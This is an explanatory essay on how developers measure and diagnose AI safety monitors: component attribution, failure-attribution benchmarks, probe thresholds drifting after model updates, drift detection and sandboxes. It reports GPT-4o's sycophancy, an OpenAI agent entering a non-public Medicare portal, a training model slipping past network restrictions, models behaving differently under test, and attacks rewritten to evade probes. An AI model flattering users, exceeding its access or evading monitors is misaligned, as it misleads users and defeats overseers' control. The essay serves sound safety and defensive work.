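OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, shows that honest feedback from many users can also mislead. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when that encouraged anger or impulsive decisions. This was a failure of the model rather than a test of a runtime monitor, but the developer of a monitor for sycophancy might well have used the same feedback to label cases for it.

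OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update's training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer, so training on their ratings can encourage flattery.

The results of OpenAI's standard tests before release were generally good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving each to a different group of users, and the small number who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training, so the favourable result was weak evidence that the training had gone well.

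Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The release checks included no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed or dismissed their doubts. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

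OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. User feedback helped reveal the problem, but it had also contributed to it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and that OpenAI would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

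User ratings measure whether people liked what happened, so they are a poor label for dangers that people enjoy or don't recognise at the time. They can also mislead about blocks, because users may give a thumbs-down when the monitor correctly blocks a dangerous request. A low rating is a reason to review a session, but highly rated sessions may need review too. OpenAI has since said that it will hold back a release over concerns about behaviour that it can't measure precisely, even when A/B tests look good.

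### The Medicare portal

Reports from outsiders also depend on someone noticing the problem. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics in a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to find information about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent viewed combined statistics and internal file names, but the portal contained no individual patients' records.

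OpenAI learned of the access in August, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack, and emailed a publicly listed government address on 10 September. That was 84 days after the access, based on the dates in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI said it had been checking the facts between learning of the access and sending the email. Its monitoring of models' reasoning probably didn't cover the June session, because that monitoring then focused on internal coding.

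The affected agency, Services Australia, had apparently noticed nothing either. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Hugging Face is a technology company and suffered an extensive intrusion, whereas Services Australia had no visible losses and the agent's activity may have looked like ordinary traffic.

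Outside reports still helped indirectly to uncover the Medicare case. Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's investigation showed what to look for, and a search of old records then found the case, which neither OpenAI's monitors nor the victim had reported. OpenAI is using about 7,000 processors for the search, which covers around 50 petabytes of data going back as far as November 2025 and costs more than $500,000 a day.

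By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. If it also published how many of them had already noticed the activity, researchers could estimate how often victims detect such access on their own. If organisations reported intrusions they had found themselves before hearing from OpenAI, researchers could check what share of those OpenAI's review had also found and roughly estimate how much the review was missing.

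## The case for tracing results to components

Planted attacks, pilots and outside reports can show that a monitoring system missed something. To repair the system, its developer also needs to know which part failed. Component attribution means working out whether a miss, a detection or a false alarm came from the classifier, the rules that determine what reaches it, or the person who read the alert.

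An overall score gives little help in deciding which component to improve. If a system stops 69% of planted attacks, the score doesn't show whether retraining the classifier would help, because the missed attacks may never have reached it.

Overall results can also hide the failure of one component when another catches most of the same attacks. Suppose detectors A and B run side by side. A catches 70 of 100 attacks, B catches 60, and together they catch 80. If an update accidentally disables B, the system still catches 70. A developer who tests each version on a fresh set of 100 attacks would get 95% confidence intervals of about 71% to 87% before the update and 60% to 78% after it. These overlap, so the developer might attribute the drop to chance. A separate count for each detector would show B's catches falling from 60 to zero.

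### What each part has to record

An engineer can trace a miss only if every part of the system leaves a record:

| Part | What it does | Record it must leave |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Captures the agent's actions and what it received | Every action, with time and session, including actions that no monitor checks |
| Routing | Decides which actions go to the monitor | The decision for each action and the rule behind it |
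| Fast filter | Screens everything it receives | Score, threshold and software version |
| Slower classifier | Examines what the filter flagged | The exact input, the verdict and the version |
| Human review | Judges the alert | When the alert arrived, what the reviewer saw and what she decided |
| Response | Blocks, pauses or reverses the action | The order given, when it took effect and whether the action had already finished |

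The engineer traces the dangerous action through these records to find the earliest point where something went wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that stopping at the last visible error confuses detection with cause. Suppose a reviewer approves the deletion of shared branches because her screen showed the command without the user's request. Her approval is the last error, but training her would not add the missing request to the screen.

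Logging comes first because every later diagnosis depends on it. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods that audit AI agents, notes that a record with too little detail and a weak method produce the same low score. If the log omits the classifier's input text, nobody can later tell whether the classifier misjudged the evidence or never received it.

### Parts in series

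In many systems an attack has to get through several stages before anything stops it. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, passes an action to its slower stage only if the fast one has flagged it. Let n₀ be the number of dangerous actions, n₁ the number that reach the monitor, n₂ the number that the filter flags, n₃ the number that the classifier confirms and n₄ the number that reviewers stop in time. Then

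n₄/n₀ = (n₁/n₀) × (n₂/n₁) × (n₃/n₂) × (n₄/n₃)

because the intermediate counts cancel. The overall detection rate is therefore the product of each stage's rate on the cases that reach it. With 90% coverage, a filter that flags 95%, a classifier that confirms 90% and reviewers who stop 90%, the result is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.69

No stage looks bad on its own, but the system lets through nearly a third of dangerous actions. To stop 90% of them, four equally good stages would each need to succeed about 97.4% of the time.

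Out of 1,000 dangerous actions, about 100 bypass the monitor, the filter drops 45, the classifier drops 85 and reviewers fail to stop 77. If the 100 that bypass the monitor were as easy to detect as the others, perfect coverage would stop about 77 of them, because later stages would miss the rest. This would raise the share of dangerous actions stopped from about 69% to 77%, while a perfect filter would raise it only to 73%.

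Developers accept these losses because false-alarm rates also multiply across stages, so the overall rate falls quickly. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones used a series of simple classifiers for tasks such as finding faces in images, where almost nothing the detector examines is a face. Ten stages that each keep 99% of faces and 30% of everything else would together keep 90% of faces and about 6 in a million of the rest. Each stage needs an extremely high detection rate, but Viola and Jones observe that machine-learning algorithms usually aim for low overall error instead.

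Multiplying the detection rates of a monitor's stages gives the system's detection rate only if each later stage's rate is measured on the cases that the previous stage passed on. For example, a monitor with a filter followed by a classifier might face 50 obvious attacks and 50 subtle ones. The filter flags all the obvious attacks and 30 of the subtle ones, which is 80% of the total. The classifier confirms 98% of the obvious attacks it receives and half of the subtle ones. Its developer tested it on a benchmark where 90% of the attacks are obvious, and it scored 93%. Multiplying 80% by 93% gives about 74%. But the filter passes on 50 obvious and 30 subtle attacks, of which the classifier confirms 49 and 15, so the system detects 64%.

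Using the same attacks for both tests would not fully solve this. If a filter catches 95 of 100 attacks and a classifier, tested alone, catches 90 of the same 100, the two in series catch between 85 and 90, depending on how many of the same attacks both miss. The developer should send each planted attack through the whole system and record where it stops. Running the classifier in shadow mode on some of the cases the filter dropped would also show how many of those cases the system could catch with a better filter.

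### Detectors in parallel

When detectors run side by side and either can raise an alert, their detections overlap. In the earlier example of 100 attacks, A and B both catch the same 50, A alone catches another 20, and B alone catches another 10, so together they catch 80.

One way to measure the contributions of detectors A and B is to remove each in turn. Without A, the system catches 60 attacks, so A adds 20. Without B, it catches 70, so B adds 10. These contributions sum to 30, although the full system catches 80, because removing one detector leaves the other to catch the 50 attacks that both detect.

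The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work, divides all 80 between the detectors. Each detector's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the developer could have installed the detectors. A adds 70 if it comes first and 20 if it comes after B, so its share is 45. B adds 60 or 10, so its share is 35. For detectors in parallel, this gives the same result as dividing one point for each caught attack equally among the detectors that caught it. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models reason under rules, divides failures similarly, counting half a unit against each layer when a response fails in two layers of its reasoning.

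A developer who wants to know how many more attacks the system would miss without B should use removal, which gives 10. The Shapley split divides credit for the current total, which might matter when dividing a maintenance budget, but it is a poor guide to what to switch off. If two detectors caught the same 70 attacks, each would have a Shapley share of 35, though the system could lose either one without missing any more attacks. Removal would put each detector's contribution at zero, but a developer who switched off both on that basis would miss all 70.

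The developer can make both calculations from the same log, for false alarms as well as detections, provided that every detector records a verdict even after another has raised the alarm. If B adds 10 detections but causes most of the false alarms, removing it may still be sensible.

Recording every verdict also exposes one component's failures when another compensates for them. *MASIF* (2026) uses the term "implicit failures" for errors that arise while several agents work together. Later steps absorb some of these errors, so they may not show in the final outcome. In a monitoring system, an attack that A misses and B catches counts as a success, but it also shows that such an attack could get through if B failed.

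### Replaying a case with one part changed

Records show where a case went wrong. To check that a particular part caused the miss, an engineer can replay the case with only that part changed. If the slower classifier cleared the branch deletion, she can run the saved input several times through both that classifier and a new one, and compare how often each flags it. She needs several runs because language models can give different answers to the same input.

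When a monitor misses something, the part that needs changing may be how the system presents evidence to the model. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) kept each monitoring model the same and used ordinary software, not a language model, to reorganise the code or session record it read into linked groups of related actions. In most combinations of model and test, the eight models became better at identifying decisions that a user should check and at finding the evidence for them. A developer who had blamed the model for the misses might have replaced it unnecessarily.

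If the new monitor blocks a command that the old one allowed, the rest of the log no longer applies, so the engineer has to restore the whole environment to its state before the command and let the agent continue from there. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) warn in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that giving an agent a corrected history in an already damaged environment tests a situation that could not have arisen.

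Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found that an apparently perfect copy of an environment may not behave like the original. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, restored them, and continued with a fixed script in place of an AI model. The restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. But five copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have exposed the fault. The saved states did not include the environment's position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed. Once they restored that position as well, every run matched the original.

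Every run had the same outcome, even when the steps differed, so the experiment doesn't show that these differences would change a conclusion about a monitor. But it does support the advice to replay a case first with nothing changed. If the old monitor no longer misses the attack in that replay, a catch by a new monitor can't be attributed to the change of monitor.

Exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on another company's servers. The engineer can then only compare many runs with the old monitor to many with the new one. Suppose damage follows in 14 of 20 runs with the old monitor and 5 of 20 with the new one. The difference is 45 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 66. This difference includes the effect of how the agent reacts to being blocked, so the monitor will look more effective if the agent gives up than if it tries another route.

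### Automatic attribution

Reading thousands of long sessions by hand is impractical, so researchers have tried using language models instead. The model is usually given the log of a failed run and has to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

Much of this work starts from Who&When, a 2025 dataset by Zhang and co-authors of expert-annotated failure logs from 127 multi-agent AI systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that the best method at the time identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases and the step responsible in only 14.2%, and that some methods did worse than guessing.

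Results have improved considerably since. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested recent models on Who&When's short logs, which average 9 steps, and its long ones, which average 29. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvo-RSI*, trained a small model together with the software around it and compared the result with many other methods. They also used Who&When Pro, a much larger successor, and TraceElephant, the benchmark that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) describes. The best results in the two comparisons were:

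| Test | Right agent | Right step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs | 68.3% (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | Su and colleagues (agent), Zheng and colleagues (step) |
| Who&When, long logs | 82.1% (Claude Opus 5) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) | Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro | 69.4% (CoEvo-RSI) | 72.4% (Qwen3.8-Max) | Su and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | 70.8% (CoEvo-RSI) | 38.4% (a model trained by reinforcement learning) | Su and colleagues |

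The ranking of individual models is uncertain. The long-log percentages that Zheng and colleagues report are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that they tested only 28 long logs. If so, Opus 4.8 identified the right step in only one more long log than Opus 5 did. It is clearer that even the best model identified the wrong step more often than the right one on long logs, so an engineer who relied on it to choose what to repair would often repair the wrong step.

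A model's activations may contain more information about the answer than its output does. Zheng and colleagues trained simple probes on the activations of small models. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the best prompting method found the right step in 14% of short logs, while a probe found it in 48%.

High scores on Who&When Pro call for particular caution because its failures are planted. Its builders replayed a successful run up to a chosen step, injected an error, and, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, kept the case only if the run then failed. This gives much more reliable labels than an expert's reading of a log, but the injected error can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined the two agent systems in Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning. A simple word-based classifier found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs, even though it looked at each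 step without the rest of the log.

In one of those systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped right after the injected error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these cases scored over 99%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Untrained models' scores fell by at most 9 points. On another benchmark, AFTraj, the word-based approach scored 66% on injected failures, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1, but only 20% on natural failures, compared with GPT-4.1's 55%. Developers choosing an attribution tool should therefore test it on natural failures from their own system.

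The scores on natural failures may also be too low, since an expert's label isn't always the only reasonable answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible causes and that earlier benchmarks made models look worse by accepting only one. For an engineer, a short list of likely steps may be nearly as useful as the exact one, so *Seeing the Whole Elephant* also reports a score that counts answers within a fixed number of steps of the label as correct.

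All of these tests concern agents that failed at a task, and none measures how well a model can find the failed stage of a monitoring system. Finding that stage is probably easier if each stage has left the records described above. An attribution model would be more useful for explaining why a classifier misread a long session than for finding the failed stage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises keeping a person responsible for any attribution with serious consequences.

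### The agent's fault and the monitor's

When an agent deletes shared branches and its monitor allows the deletion, both have failed. Correcting either failure would have prevented the damage, so someone looking for a single decisive error could reasonably pick either one. The developer needs to assess the agent and the monitor separately.

The agent's error and the monitor's error may also occur far apart. An agent may misread a request before the monitor could have recognised any danger, and counting that misreading as a miss would be unfair. The monitor's error begins at the first action for which its input contained enough evidence to justify an alert.

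Counting agent misbehaviour and monitor misses together can make a monitor seem to improve when it has become worse. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20 of every 1,000 sessions and the monitor misses 30% of these, so 6 sessions end in damage. After an update, the agent misbehaves in only 8 of every 1,000 sessions, but the monitor misses half of them. Damage falls to 4 sessions even though the monitor's miss rate has risen from 30% to 50%. To separate the two effects, the developer can run the old and new monitors on the same recorded misbehaviour.

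Sometimes the test itself is defective and neither is at fault. *Verifying the Verifiers* studies this problem in software-engineering benchmarks, where an agent may fail because the task was broken. Its best automated judge, which could run code to investigate, reached a kappa of 0.83, close to the 0.93 between human annotators. Weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task. The same bias in a monitor's test would benefit its developer, who could discard real misses as faulty test cases.

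### When the fault lies between the parts

The main objection to component attribution is that a system can fail even when each part works as designed. Mirto and colleagues call this a decomposition mismatch. Developers conventionally gain confidence in a system by testing its components and a limited set of their interactions, but agents often fail because of how planning, memory, tools and people work together. Mirto and colleagues conclude that developers should validate whole sequences of actions in context.

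Monitoring systems are open to the same objection. Suppose a new filter flags more attacks but also doubles the number of alerts. Reviewers fall behind and answer too late. The filter passes its own test, and the reviewers are as accurate as ever. A new review procedure that puts the most dangerous alerts first would solve the problem, but it makes little difference with the old filter, which never caused a backlog. The overall detection rates might be:

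| | Old review procedure | New review procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 70% | 71% |
| New filter | 62% | 85% |

A developer who tested one change at a time would reject the filter, which lowers the result by 8 points on its own, and see little point in the new procedure, which raises it by 1. Yet the best system uses both. Adding the separate effects would predict 63%, but the combined system reaches 85%, so the other 22 points come from the interaction.

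Developers can therefore test combinations as well as components. With two versions of each of the six parts, there are 64 possible systems. Testing the original, each change alone and each pair of changes takes only 22 of them. These tests would miss a problem that appears only when three parts change together. They also cover only parts that the developer controls, which excludes an attacker who studies the new filter.

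Some harms may not come from a faulty component. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes failures that better records could explain from diffuse causation, in which harm emerges from many actions that were each reasonable. It holds that such harm can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group. When several errors jointly cause a failure and no single correction is enough, *DCFA* (2026) recommends blaming the error whose correction would reduce failure the most. An engineer can use this rule to decide where to start, but she still has to rerun the whole system after each repair to see whether the harm has stopped.

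## The case against relying on a measured detection rate

A detection rate can come from planted attacks, pilots, outside reports or component tests. Sceptics argue that even if the rate is accurate for the cases it was measured on, it should not be applied to future cases, because attackers adapt to the monitor, the monitored model changes, and an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test. On this view, a monitor that caught 90% of attacks last month could miss any share of next month's attacks.

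Suppose d is the measured detection rate, q is the share of next month's dangerous cases that differ from the tested ones in a way that affects detection, and x is the monitor's unknown detection rate on those. The overall rate next month will be

(1 − q)d + qx

If d is 90% and q is 20%, the overall detection rate lies between 72% and 92%, depending on x. That range would still be useful, but nobody has measured q, and where the threat is an attacker, the attacker largely chooses q. If all the attacks are new, the overall rate is x. Testing another thousand old attacks makes the estimate of d more precise but doesn't help to estimate q or x.

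There is good evidence that attackers can adapt. The probe Google DeepMind selected for Gemini missed 42% of attacks that a model had rewritten to evade monitors. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried protecting one classifier with a second, on the theory that an input tailored to fool the first will make the two disagree. The second classifier flagged 37 of 49 attacks that had fooled the first. In a separate experiment, an attacker with full access to two closely related classifiers targeted both, and 11 of 20 attacks fooled both. The experiments used different classifiers, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the 37 of 49 result applies only to attackers who don't target the second classifier.

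A model that recognises a test can also distort the measured detection rate. If it behaves well throughout, the tester has no misbehaviour to score the monitor on. If it misbehaves openly because it treats the test as having no real consequences, the monitor gets easier cases than it would in use, and the measured detection rate is too high. According to OpenAI's *Research and releases*, the company has studied how agents' behaviour differs between safety evaluations and production, and has explored how those differences relate to the way models interpret an evaluation's purpose.

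OpenAI, which relies heavily on monitors, has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, which gives the sceptics some support. In late 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Because of this finding, OpenAI wants the criteria for crossing the first limit to focus on how well people can monitor the models.

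### Willison's case for fixed limits

One response is to look for protection that doesn't depend on a detection rate. Willison (2026) argues for this in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, written the day Anthropic announced the feature. He is unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are non-deterministic, meaning the same input can get different answers. He wants coding agents to run by default in a sandbox with fixed rules that restrict their access to files and the network.

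Willison points out that auto mode could let an agent install a harmful software package, because its default rules allowed any package that a project already lists. If the list doesn't specify exact versions, an attacker who has taken over one of the packages can supply a harmful new version. Willison cited an attack of this kind that same morning involving the package LiteLLM. A sandbox might not prevent the installation, but it could prevent the package from sending out stolen data.

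Non-determinism is probably the weaker part of his argument, because a probe with a fixed threshold always gives the same result on the same input and can still miss attacks. A sandbox's greater advantage is that its rules concern questions with definite answers. For example, whether an agent can connect to an outside server doesn't depend on what the user meant, so a tester can check it directly without waiting for a rare attack.

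For the same reason, a sandbox can't separate wanted deletions of the shared branches from unwanted ones. If it cuts the agent off from the team's server, the branches are safe, but the agent can't publish its work there. If it allows the connection and the agent's account has permission to delete, both kinds of deletion go through. The default rules that Willison reproduces list the deletion of remote branches among the actions to block, but a person or a program still has to determine whether the user asked for a deletion.

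### A threshold can fail while the ranking holds

The sceptics' claim about changing models is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can update a model and leave everything else alone. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on one version of a model, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied the same probes and thresholds to a later version.

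Developers often judge a probe by how well it ranks prompts, usually measured as the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This probability doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a prompt, so it can stay the same while the error rates change.

Suppose harmless prompts have an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 3, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts. An update then adds or subtracts the same amount from every score:

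| | Ranking measure | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Every score rises by 1 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |

Shire and Kim tested 16 updates of public models, two of them on two datasets, which made 18 cases. They counted the threshold as having failed if the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half:

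| Type of update | Cases | False alarms at least doubled | False alarms at least halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from a base model to its instruction-following version | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Mostly between instruction-following versions or training stages | 9 | 2 | 1 |

The false-alarm rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-following version of Mistral-7B v0.1 replaced the base model. The ranking measure fell only slightly, from 0.917 to 0.911. Detection rose from 40% to 79% because more prompts of every kind scored above the threshold. An operator would have noticed this failure from the large increase in alerts.

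Only one failure went in the other direction, but it is more worrying. When Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from v0.1 to v0.2, the false-alarm rate fell to roughly a twentieth of its earlier level and the detection rate fell from 74% to 37%. The ranking measure was again almost unchanged, going from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator would have seen fewer alerts and might have concluded the new model was better behaved.

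A failure rate of eight in nine probably overstates the danger to a deployed monitor. Most of those cases start from a base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions and which few companies would offer to users. In the second group, both updates that raised false alarms also changed the text format around the user's prompt, so the new weights may not have been the cause. Four later training steps in that group changed the false-alarm rate by less than a quarter. The models were small and public, and Shire and Kim make no claim about any deployed system.

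A safety update can cause more false alarms than a general update. Shire and Kim compared brief additional training on general instructions with the same amount of training on safety data. After 25 steps, false alarms in the worst-affected layer were 1.6 times the target with the general data and 21 times with one of the safety datasets.

These results concern monitors that read the activations of the model they watch, as the Gemini probes do. When auto mode launched, its classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 regardless of which model the user had chosen for the main session. Changing the agent therefore wouldn't shift the classifier's scores on identical text, though a new agent may issue different commands. Replacing the classifier's own model could shift its scores.

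### Checking and resetting the threshold

A developer can check for this failure without labelling anything new. It keeps the harmless prompts that it used to set the threshold, runs them through the updated model and compares the scores. Let T be the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ the mean and standard deviation of the scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities afterwards. Shire and Kim estimate how much the false-alarm rate has changed as

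G = S((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / S((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

where S(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. When every score rises by 1 in the example above, G is about 9.

Shire and Kim tested this formula on probes in 156 combinations of layer, update and dataset from the first group. It flagged 92% of the damaged combinations and cleared 90% of the undamaged ones, while a rule based on the ranking measure flagged only 2% of the damaged ones. Simply counting how many stored prompts exceeded the threshold worked about as well as the formula, flagging 94% of the damaged combinations and clearing 89% of the undamaged ones, so a developer could start with that.

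After the check raises an alarm, the developer can reset the threshold so that the probe again flags 1% of the stored prompts. In the nine cases of the first group, this returned the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target (for example, 1.02% instead of 1%). But a reset doesn't always restore the old detection rate. In the case with the largest rise, the probe detected 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40% before the update.

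The reset works only if the stored prompts are harmless. Someone who can add harmful prompts to the collection can raise the threshold, because the reset counts them as harmless. When harmful prompts with high scores made up 1% of a 1,000-prompt collection, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Using recent live traffic instead of stored prompts introduces another risk, even if nobody tampers with the traffic. One method that does this assumes that harmful prompts make up the same share of traffic before and after the update. When that share rose from 1% to 5%, the method cut the detection rate to between 20% and 32%. A wave of attacks could therefore make the monitor less sensitive when the operator most needs it.

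Shire and Kim also considered an attacker who controls the update. They targeted three categories of harm. In one category, three of five attempts substantially reduced detection, and neither the ranking rule nor the estimate from harmless prompts raised an alarm. A check using 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category caught all three. They added this check after seeing the attack results, and no attacker tried to evade it, so it has not been seriously tested.

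### Watching for change between updates

A developer usually knows when it has updated a model, but it may not know when attackers or users change their behaviour. A drift detector can look for such changes in the monitor's scores. Leong tested one on four safety classifiers, with five kinds of change, 20 random repetitions and two window sizes, which gives 800 combinations.

The detector compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equally large sample from the start of the stream. For each possible score, it calculated the share of each sample at or below that score. It raised an alarm if the two shares differed by more than a threshold at any score. Leong paired each changed stream with an unchanged one and counted a success only if the detector raised an alarm after the change and raised none on the unchanged stream. The detector succeeded in 694 of the 800 combinations, or 86.8%. With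 samples of 100, the average delay was about 40 inputs.

One detector raised a false alarm on between 2.0% and 9.5% of unchanged streams, depending on the classifier. A second detector did so on 0.0% to 1.0%, though it had a larger reference sample. When Leong used more varied traffic, like that of a real service, the first detector's false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless its threshold was recalibrated on representative traffic.

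The 86.8% measures how often the detector flagged a change in scores, and it doesn't show that the classifiers had become less accurate. Leong's changed streams contained mostly harmful prompts and the reference streams harmless ones, so the change was large. An operator is more likely to face a few new attacks among many ordinary requests. In a window of 100 scores, one attack can alter the largest difference by at most 0.01, but a standard test on two samples of 100 reports a change at the usual 5% level only when that difference reaches about 0.19. Drift detection can therefore identify a broad change in traffic but will almost never catch a rare attack.

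Leong found another silent failure that comparing old and new versions of a model wouldn't reveal. Some monitors are language models that reason before giving a score, and an operator may cap their output length to save money. With a cap of 16 tokens, the older models o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid score in 100 attempts. The surrounding software recorded the empty replies as a default score, so the monitor seemed to be working.

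As a monitor, o3 needed about 46 tokens to return a valid score half the time on simple harmless inputs, and about 117 on attacks. With a cap of 80 tokens, it would return valid scores for most of the harmless inputs but fail on most of the attacks. Leong didn't establish whether the attacks' harmfulness or their length caused the difference, but in either case an operator who had tested the cap only on ordinary traffic could miss the failures.

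### Revalidation

These failures suggest that developers can answer the sceptics by measuring the detection rate again after each change. The developer should rerun a fixed set of trusted reference cases through the whole monitoring system, at the threshold in use, whenever the model, the prompt format, or the monitor's instructions or output limit change. Shire and Kim cite other researchers who independently recommend checking a probe at its working threshold after every update.

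The collection needs both harmless and harmful cases. Harmless cases can show whether false alarms have changed, but Shire and Kim's attack on the update shows that detection can fall without any change in false alarms. The harmless cases should come from the developer's own traffic, because in one study that Shire and Kim cite, resetting a threshold restored the intended false-alarm rate only when the new harmless inputs came from the same population as the original ones.

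The size of the collection determines which changes the developer can detect. If a monitor flags 10 of 1,000 harmless cases, its false-alarm rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. The developer would clearly see a rise to 15% but could miss a rise to 1.3%. If the monitor flags 37 of 50 harmful cases in some category, its detection rate is 74%, with an interval of about 60% to 84%. Fifty cases are enough to notice a fall to 37%, but too few to be sure of a fall to 69%.

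To keep the cases trusted, the developer has to limit who can edit them, record where each one came from, and keep at least the harmful ones secret from the people who train the model and the monitor. The developer also has to replace cases that have become too easy, as Anthropic did when its newest models resisted every attack in its original browser test. It should keep some old cases, because otherwise a change in the score could come from the new cases instead of the new model.

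Companies that use another developer's model may not know when it changes. They can ask for advance notice or pay for access to a fixed version. If neither is available, running the reference cases daily would limit how long a failure could go unnoticed.

A developer can also keep checking between formal tests. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's expanded monitoring system, in which probes screen activity first and an AI reviewer examines what they flag. OpenAI sends internal Codex use and reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks) straight to the reviewer. The reviewer also gets a random 5% of the activity that the probes cleared. This lets it find some of the probes' misses, but it can't find problems that it misses too.

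Revalidation works well for changes that the developer makes or can detect, but less well against attackers, who can adapt the day after a test, and models that recognise the reference cases. In the formula at the start, revalidation keeps d up to date and turns some of q into tested cases, but the rest of q remains. There is therefore still good reason to prefer, as Willison does, limits that don't depend on recognising an attack.

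### Fixed limits also fail

However, fixed limits need maintenance and can contain mistakes. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter network restrictions and continuous security testing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to research. In August, OpenAI had still not moved many of the tasks involving Astra to the new environments. Monitoring is also costly. OpenAI estimated that it added 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered.

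The stronger isolation failed within weeks, on 20 September 2026, when a research model in training used a configuration error to get past the network restrictions and gain limited internet access. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

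The network restrictions were a deterministic protection, the kind Willison prefers. If a deterministic rule contains a mistake, it lets the same action through every time, and the people relying on it may not know until something else raises an alarm. But catching one breach isn't enough to establish a detection rate.

A sandbox also becomes less restrictive as the system becomes more useful. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, but employees who use a model for their work can give it access to the wider internet and the company's chat service and code. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on the model's alignment and system-level controls once people are using it. OpenAI also concludes from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone isn't enough for highly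 capable models.

Willison asked for a sandbox by default, and nothing in this record is evidence against one. A sandbox reduces how many dangerous actions a monitor has to catch, and a monitor can reveal when the sandbox has failed. A developer who uses both has to show that the combination is good enough.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee an AI system's safety mathematically, but says a safety case should still be clear enough to check and should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

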